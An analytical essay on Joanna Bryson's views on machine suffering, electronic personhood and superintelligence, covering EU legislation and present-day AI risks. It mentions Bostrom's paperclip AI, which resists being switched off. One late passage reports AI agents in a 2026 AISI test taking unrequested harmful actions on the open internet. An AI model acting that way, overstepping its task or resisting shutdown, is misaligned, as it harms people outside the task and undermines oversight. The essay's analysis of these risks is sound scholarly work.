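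Bryson tries to avoid this problem by remaining agnostic about whether machines have experiences and not giving them motives that involve suffering. She says engineers already know how to do this, and mentions chess programs and refrigerators. Her 2013 slides describe a robot's suffering as a permanent decline in its behaviour after neglect, insult or other subordination, which a designer could check for. But people who worry about suffering in machines are worried that a machine might feel bad, and it could feel bad and keep working. Whether a machine suffers is also harder to judge for a system trained on human writing than for a refrigerator. Such a system learned to talk from people who feel pain, so its talk of pain is poor evidence that it feels any, and its not mentioning pain would prove little either.

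Bryson says that if someone showed that useful intelligence requires pain or social striving, society should stop and work out how much moral standing to allow machines. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that someone would notice in time.

### The prediction that experience would cure the confusion

Bryson once expected the public to stop mistaking machines for persons. In 1998 Bryson and Kime suggested that schoolchildren build AI "portraits" of themselves and their friends. A portrait might talk like the child and claim to like the same things, but the child would know that people controlled it. Bryson and Kime predicted that children would eventually find it as easy to tell a friend from an AI portrait as from a painted one. In *Just an Artifact* (2011), they repeated the prediction for artificial companions and argued that direct experience of AI would change people's empathy more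 than ethical arguments would.

In a later blog post, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, written as she began a fellowship at Princeton, Bryson said that whether she and Kime were right was an empirical question and that she was "increasingly doubting" that they were. She thought emotional engagement with something that seems humanoid might be inevitable.

Later evidence supports the doubt. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, surveyed 300 US residents and found that about two thirds attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. More frequent users attributed more. The survey cannot show that using ChatGPT caused the belief, because people who already found it lifelike may have used it more. But if familiarity strongly reduced such beliefs, frequent users should have been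 more sceptical. In other experiments, people could say that an AI system knew what it was doing or that it merely "knew", in scare quotes, and most declined the weaker wording.

Bryson and Kime could fairly reply that their pupils were going to build the portraits, whereas most people only talk to chatbots that companies have designed to be agreeable. The prediction may still prove right in the classroom, but it looks wrong for the general public, so Bryson has to rely more on rules about design.

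### Electronic persons

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU consider making some robots legal persons. *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux 2016) started from a gap in the law on damages. A victim could normally recover by tracing the harm to someone who could have foreseen and avoided it, or by proving that a product was defective. A robot that went on learning after its sale might do damage that met neither condition. Delvaux listed several possible remedies, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register. The final option on the list was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage they caused. A robot's compensation fund could also receive and invest payments for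 the robot's work.

In February 2017 Parliament passed a more cautious version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. It put electronic personhood off to "the long run" and left out both the "specific rights" and the robot's earnings. Delvaux's draft had called for other parties to bear less responsibility the more a robot could learn. The resolution instead called for the robot's trainer to bear more, and said that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". It asked the European Commission to study electronic personhood alongside the other remedies, but did not create any electronic persons.

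In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Bryson, Diamantis and Grant called electronic personhood "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They argued that a legal system exists to protect the people it already recognises, so any new kind of legal person has to serve those people's interests. They reviewed earlier legal fictions of personhood, some of which had led to abuse or incoherence. In their view, the difficulty of holding an electronic person to account when it violated someone's rights outweighed any moral interest that personhood might protect. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), Bryson said that her co-authors, both law professors, had far more influence on the paper than she did.

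Suppose a logistics firm with €50 million in assets places a warehouse robot in an electronic person and gives that person €100,000. The robot starts a fire that destroys €900,000 of a neighbour's stock. The firm would pay the full amount if it were liable, but if only the electronic person is liable, the neighbour recovers €100,000 and loses €800,000. The electronic person goes bankrupt, and the firm keeps its other assets.

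The arrangement would also make fires more likely. Suppose a €40,000 sensor would cut the chance of this fire from 10% to 2%. For a firm that is liable for everything, the sensor saves an average of 0.08 × €900,000, or €72,000, so it is worth buying. If the firm can lose only the €100,000, the sensor saves an average of 0.08 × €100,000, or €8,000, so the firm is better off not buying it.

Delvaux's draft would have protected some victims better than this. It let the robot's fund limit claims for property damage but not for other harm, so a neighbour who suffered burns would have been in a stronger position than one whose stock was destroyed by fire.

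A defender of electronic persons could point out that companies are legal persons too, and that the firm can already put its robot in a subsidiary with €100,000. The neighbour would often lose just as much. This shows that the trouble comes from limited liability, whether a company or an electronic person holds the robot. But a company has human directors with legal duties, whom a court can punish, and an electronic person might have none. The abuse of thinly funded subsidiaries is a reason to supervise them more closely rather than to create another place to put liabilities.

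Insurance is a better answer to the example. If the law made the firm insure its robot for €1 million, the neighbour would recover everything. An insurer that charged according to risk would also give the firm a reason to buy the sensor. But the same policy would work if the firm owned the robot, as it does for cars. Parliament itself listed compulsory insurance as an option separate from personhood. Once the cover is adequate, electronic personhood adds nothing for the victim. Bryson and her co-authors therefore have the stronger argument, at least for machines whose own interests are not at stake.

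### Where things stand in 2026

Lawmakers have mostly taken Bryson's position. The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in an October 2020 resolution on liability the European Parliament said AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In the United States, Idaho has barred personhood for AI, animals, objects and features of the environment. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for a similar range of things. Courts elsewhere seem unlikely to make AI a legal person unless legislation requires them to.

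The legislators deny AI personhood for different reasons from Bryson's. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, used legislative history and conversations with state representatives to examine why some states recognise embryos as persons but not AI. It found that legislators used genetics as the test, whereas Bryson's test is whether somebody designed and made the thing. Both tests exclude chatbots, but a person built from synthetic DNA might pass the genetic test and still be the kind of product that Bryson wants nobody to make.

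None of these laws settles the moral question. Idaho also denies personhood to animals, but it still punishes people for cruelty to them. Anthropic, a leading AI company, said in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it was uncertain whether its Claude models might have some kind of consciousness or moral status, now or in the future. It also said it cared about Claude's wellbeing partly for Claude's own sake.

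Anthropic owns Claude and sells access to it, which Bryson argues would be wrong if Claude were a moral patient. Under her rule, a company with serious doubts about whether a system would be a patient must settle them before building it, or remove whatever caused them. Nobody knows how to do either with confidence, so applying the rule strictly would stop much of the industry. Letting companies build whatever they do not firmly believe to be a patient would permit nearly anything.

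The argument also doesn't cover what people would owe to a machine that was already a moral patient. Bryson's objection to owning modified clones suggests that the makers of such a machine would at least have to give up ownership. She does not say who would then maintain it, pay for its electricity or decide whether to switch it off. People who should not have had a child still have to look after them, and a company that broke Bryson's rule would presumably have similar duties.

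## Why did Bryson think superintelligence was the wrong way to describe the risks of AI?

Bryson thought the reasoning behind superintelligence was sound but that people were applying it to the wrong thing. She argued that human civilisation is already a system that improves its own ability to learn, grows very fast and does unintended damage. She therefore wanted people to worry less about a future machine and more about what governments and companies do with the AI they have. Her list of present dangers is still good. Her reasons for discounting the risk from a future machine are weaker, because they depend on AI systems being narrow and on designers specifying what those systems can do.

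### How the view developed

In August 2013 Bryson spoke on the IJCAI panel in Beijing about what would happen if AI succeeded. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013) recalled an argument over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. When one optimist said that disasters wipe out only a group, not everyone, she answered, "Groups are getting bigger". She evidently did not rule out catastrophe.

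That December she wrote a blog post called "The Intelligence Explosion started 10,000 years ago (+/- 2,000)". An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth that would follow if each gain in a system's intelligence helped it to make the next one. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that very clever machines would set one off by designing even cleverer ones. Bryson set out her alternative in a talk at Oxford in May 2014. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Containing the intelligence explosion* (2014), she would argue that "intelligence explosion" accurately describes what humanity and its culture have done to the planet since the dawn of writing, "arguably the first form of AI". She also planned to ask whether describing "the" singularity, another name for the explosion, as a future event rather than a past one helps the public. Bryson (2015) reported that about 100 London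 futurists who heard a similar talk had not expected its direction at all.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the subject famous with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a comment below her 2016 essay on the Principles of Robotics, Bryson wrote that she had never disputed the "logical soundness" of his idea. She said he had "misapplied it" if he thought nothing would happen until "a mystical new technology sets in", because governments and corporations already cause the problem he describes.

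In *Living with AGI*, Bryson (2018) listed four meanings that people give to "artificial general intelligence". Some use the term to insult AI researchers for neglecting the big picture. Others mean a single algorithm that would make its owner all-knowing, or a machine that becomes more human as it becomes more intelligent. She dismissed both ideas. The remaining meaning, which had merged with superintelligence, is a system that learns how to learn and so grows exponentially. She wrote that "the mathematical logic is sound" here, but that people "over anthropomorphise it and shunt it into the future". She gave the full argument in *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society* (2019).

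### No mind can search everything

Bryson starts from a limit on all computation. An agent with 100 possible actions has 100 × 100, or 10,000, possible two-step plans. It has 100ⁿ possible plans of n steps, so there are 10²⁰ plans of ten steps. A machine that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and in the same time a machine a million times faster could check all the plans that are only three steps longer.

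This argument rules out an all-knowing algorithm, but Bostrom's case never depended on one. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* quotes his definition, under which a superintelligence only has to think far better than people do in nearly every field that matters. A chess player who sees three moves further than an opponent will usually win, although neither can search the whole game. People face the same limit as machines, yet they far surpassed the other apes.

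Bryson also cites the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But most possible problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve those, so one method can still be better than another at every problem people care about.

Her explanation of how humans cope with the limit arguably supports Bostrom's argument. She says human technology is so advanced because language lets many people search at once and share the good tricks they find. This works if the searchers can divide up the problem, and can recognise and communicate a solution. Thousands of copies of one AI model could meet those conditions at least as well as thousands of people. Bryson notes that running two computations at once doubles the space and energy they need, even when it doubles the speed. These demands could slow the growth of a machine intelligence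 considerably, but they are no reason for it to stop at the human level.

### Motives and components

Bryson argued that the drive for status comes from evolution, so intelligence alone does not make a mind want to dominate others or win their acceptance. By 2018 machines could already beat people at arithmetic, chess and lip-reading, and none had shown any ambition. She concluded that even very powerful AI was most unlikely to be very humanlike, because it would have different motives and rewards.

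This is a good answer to films about resentful robots. But in *Architects of Intelligence*, Bostrom says he worries that a machine would be very good at pursuing a goal other than the one people really wanted it to have, not that it would hate people. In his best-known example, an AI with the job of making paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including people. Even without pride or fear, it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would make fewer paper clips if it were off.

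One of Bryson's studies complicates her expectation that machines will be unlike people. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Bryson and Arvind Narayanan examined a model that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. The model derives these numbers from the words that appear near it in about 840 billion words of web text, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. The researchers used word lists from psychologists' tests of unconscious bias. For example, they measured how much closer the names of flowers were to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and did the same for insects. They then divided the difference between the flower and insect averages by the spread across all the names. The resulting score is 0 if there is no bias and at most 2.

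The model associated pleasantness more with flowers than with insects (a score of 1.50), and more with European American names than with African American ones (1.41). It also linked men's names with careers and women's names with family (1.81). In another test, how closely it associated each of 50 occupations with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs. The study did not examine motives, but it showed that a model with no wants had learned human prejudices, and some accurate facts about employment, that nobody had deliberately put there.

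Bryson accepts that a machine might develop subgoals its makers did not foresee, and she relies on design to prevent it. She calls "ludicrous" both the chess robot that learns to shoot the people who switch it off at night and the filing robot that turns the planet into paper clips. She argues that nobody has ever made a chess program that can fire a gun or that represents any resource off the board, except perhaps time. Intelligence alone would not give a program these abilities, just as it would not enable a snake to play the flute. Choosing what a system can perceive and do is part of systems engineering, which is older than the computer.

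This argument is convincing for a chess program, but much less so for an AI agent with a web browser and a command line, which can do most of what a person can do at a computer. Its designers choose to give it those tools, but they do not list everything it might do with them. Bryson also accepts that corporations try to dominate, which she attributes to their human components and to the "undisciplined, evolutionary means" through which they grow. Developers train language models on human writing and then reinforce whatever behaviour scores well, so her explanation may apply in part to AI too.

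### The explosion that has already happened

Bryson rejects the chess robot but says superintelligence itself is not a ludicrous idea. She calls it "an excellent description of human culture over the last 10,000 years", a period she dates from the invention of writing. (The earliest known writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, so her date fits farming better.) People have used technology to add to their intelligence, and nobody carefully designed the resulting system, whose side effects include global warming and the loss of species. Bryson has compared this with the paper clip example, because people are replacing the world's large wild animals with cows, sheep and dogs without anyone having decided to do so. She adds that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made a similar point when they described corporations and governments as AI.

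Whether this counts as superintelligence depends on the definition. Bryson means a system that learns how to learn, which includes human culture, while Bostrom means performance far above the human level. Civilisation can do far more than any single person, but it still consists of people. A company cannot do what all its staff refuse to do, and it can usually make decisions only as fast as its managers can. A machine that met Bostrom's definition might not be limited in either way. An explosion that began thousands of years ago does not rule out a faster one, and if anything it shows that such growth can happen.

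Undark repeats an analogy by the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which engineers building a dam flood an anthill because they have other priorities. Human culture has already treated many species this way. Bryson replies that people have not wiped out the many species, especially microbes, on which they directly depend, so there is no real reason to think AI would extinguish humanity. This comparison is not very reassuring, because it applies only for as long as AI depends on humans.

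In the same Undark essay, from 2017, Robert Hart answered sceptics who called superintelligence too distant to matter by pointing out that Bostrom had not claimed a breakthrough was near. Bostrom's argument requires only that an intelligence explosion is possible and that its consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing early. Bryson already grants that it is possible, so this part of Hart's reply does not count against her view.

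Hart also doubted that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present problems, because the critics had offered no evidence that it does. He mentioned a new Cambridge research centre on AI, founded with $13 million that a sister centre for existential risk had done much to secure. One research centre is weak evidence about public attention, but Bryson has no better evidence for her view. She wrote in 2018 that people must address these problems now, "not prepare for them in 20 years", although a society can do both. Bryson had partly conceded the point earlier, at the start of her Princeton fellowship. If pictures of the Terminator made more people think about inequality and the future of work, she wrote, "maybe that's not a bad thing".

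### The 2018 argument against the AI of 2026

One of the chapter's forecasts is now out of date. Bryson thought that much of AI's recent growth came from using machine learning to "mine" what people and nature had already discovered, citing the word-association study as support. She expected this strategy to "soon plateau" once human and artificial intelligence shared the same, still expanding, boundary of knowledge. AI has since gone past that boundary by proving major theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove.

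She predicted a plateau only for mining, not for AI as a whole. Developers have since relied more on training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the answers that pass a check. Her account of search helps explain AI's success in mathematics, because a computer can recognise a correct formal proof. But the passage would have led a reader in 2019 to expect, wrongly, that machines would catch up with human knowledge and then advance alongside it.

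The chess program example has also dated. In July 2026, AI agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took harmful actions on the open internet that nobody had requested, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI mainly attributes this to the agents' persistence in trying to finish their task, though it does not yet know how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Their behaviour was still close to the kind of unforeseen subgoal that Bryson thought good design would exclude, and it did not depend on the agents having ambitions of their own.

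AISI's account also supports her on responsibility. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters against cyber misuse. It admits that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as the models improved. It now plans tighter network controls, live monitoring and more checks on whether tasks are solvable, which is the systems engineering that Bryson recommends. She argues that a company can answer for what a neural network does without explaining every number inside it, just as it answers for its accounts without knowing how its accountants' brains are wired. This seems right, but it only settles who should answer for a system's behaviour after the event. AISI knew who was running the test and still did not anticipate what the agents would do.

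### The risks Bryson put first

In an April 2016 note, Bryson wrote that AI's main threats were the "empowerment of government & corporations" and the erasure of privacy, liberty and variation, which would leave society less robust. A 2017 summary on O'Reilly's *Joanna Bryson* emphasises people using AI to predict and manipulate behaviour.

Bryson draws her theory of how power shifts from biology. Animals that communicate more are more likely to cooperate, and cooperation moves some autonomy from the individual to the group. In a passage she wrote in 2014 and reprinted in *Living with AGI*, she suggests this could explain why British and American children are supervised much more closely than they used to be. Technology makes policing children easier, so parents and authorities may do more of it even if they are no more fearful or eager to police them than before. Another hypothesis she mentions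 is that economic growth has raised the value of every life.

Groups that gain power are not necessarily fair. Some monkey troops let any member protest at its treatment, while others enforce a strict hierarchy. The difference depends partly on whether food is easy to defend, and no monkey chooses it. Bryson worries that human societies could become more despotic in a similar way. She refers to the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought lawmakers would be fair if they did not know which position in society they would occupy, but good enough predictions would remove that ignorance.

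Bryson's most useful point about privacy is that with a better general model of human behaviour, it takes less information about any one person to predict what they will do. Staying off social media therefore gives little protection. Prediction makes people easier to manipulate and exposes them to persecution for their beliefs, and fear of either may stop them from sharing new ideas. She recommends strong encryption without back doors. She also supports treating personal data as part of a person, so that others could lease it for an agreed purpose but never own or resell it. She concedes that data may be much harder to defend than physical property, because it is difficult to prove that somebody has accessed it.

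She is less careful about elections. Early in the 2019 chapter she reports "increasing evidence" that the targeting of swing voters changed the results of the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum. Later she says only that people have alleged an effect. The later wording is safer, because proof that a campaign targeted voters does not show how many it persuaded. She also overstates her foresight when she says she "predicted 2016 in 2014", because in the earlier text she foresaw that models would predict how people vote, but not who would win.

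Bryson is more cautious about inequality. Income inequality and political polarisation rise and fall together, and by 2018 both were as high in wealthy countries as they had been around the First World War. Wages stopped keeping pace with productivity in about 1978, and she thinks such an abrupt change looks more like the result of policy than of technology. She and others, including the political scientist Nolan McCarty, were also exploring the idea that some technologies remove costs that once protected local businesses. Cheap transport, for example, lets people who would otherwise buy from a nearby supplier all buy from the best one. Railways and the telegraph may have concentrated wealth in this way in the nineteenth century, as digital services do now.

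She adds that much of the digital economy escapes taxation because no money changes hands. Customers scan their own groceries, fill in airlines' forms, and exchange their data and attention for online services. Her main remedy is to tax wealth, such as a corporation's market value, instead of relying on income taxes, and to share the revenue among the countries whose people supply the data. She recognises that this would need international agreements that do not exist. She rejects a tax on robots, partly because AI has no unit like horsepower for measuring how many workers an algorithm replaces. She also opposes a universal basic income, which she fears governments would fund by cutting public services, and prefers higher minimum wages and support for people who are retraining.

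Bryson's gravest warning is about governments that come to see some of their own people as more trouble than they are worth. AI makes such people easier to find. It could also provide labour and new ideas that a state owns completely, and Bryson feared that hype about AI would lead governments to undervalue human lives. More capable AI makes this danger worse, because a government that thought it could do without certain workers might be right. Here her concerns are closer to Bostrom's than she suggests, since how much harm an AI's owners can do depends partly on how powerful it is.

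Bryson applied the same reasoning to weapons. She signed the 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers on autonomous weapons, but disliked the phrase "killer robots" in headlines about it. She thinks such language encourages taxpayers to see robots as sentient competitors, which protects the people and organisations that decide to use the robots. In her view, the letter itself made clear that the real threat is taking humans out of real-time decisions to kill.
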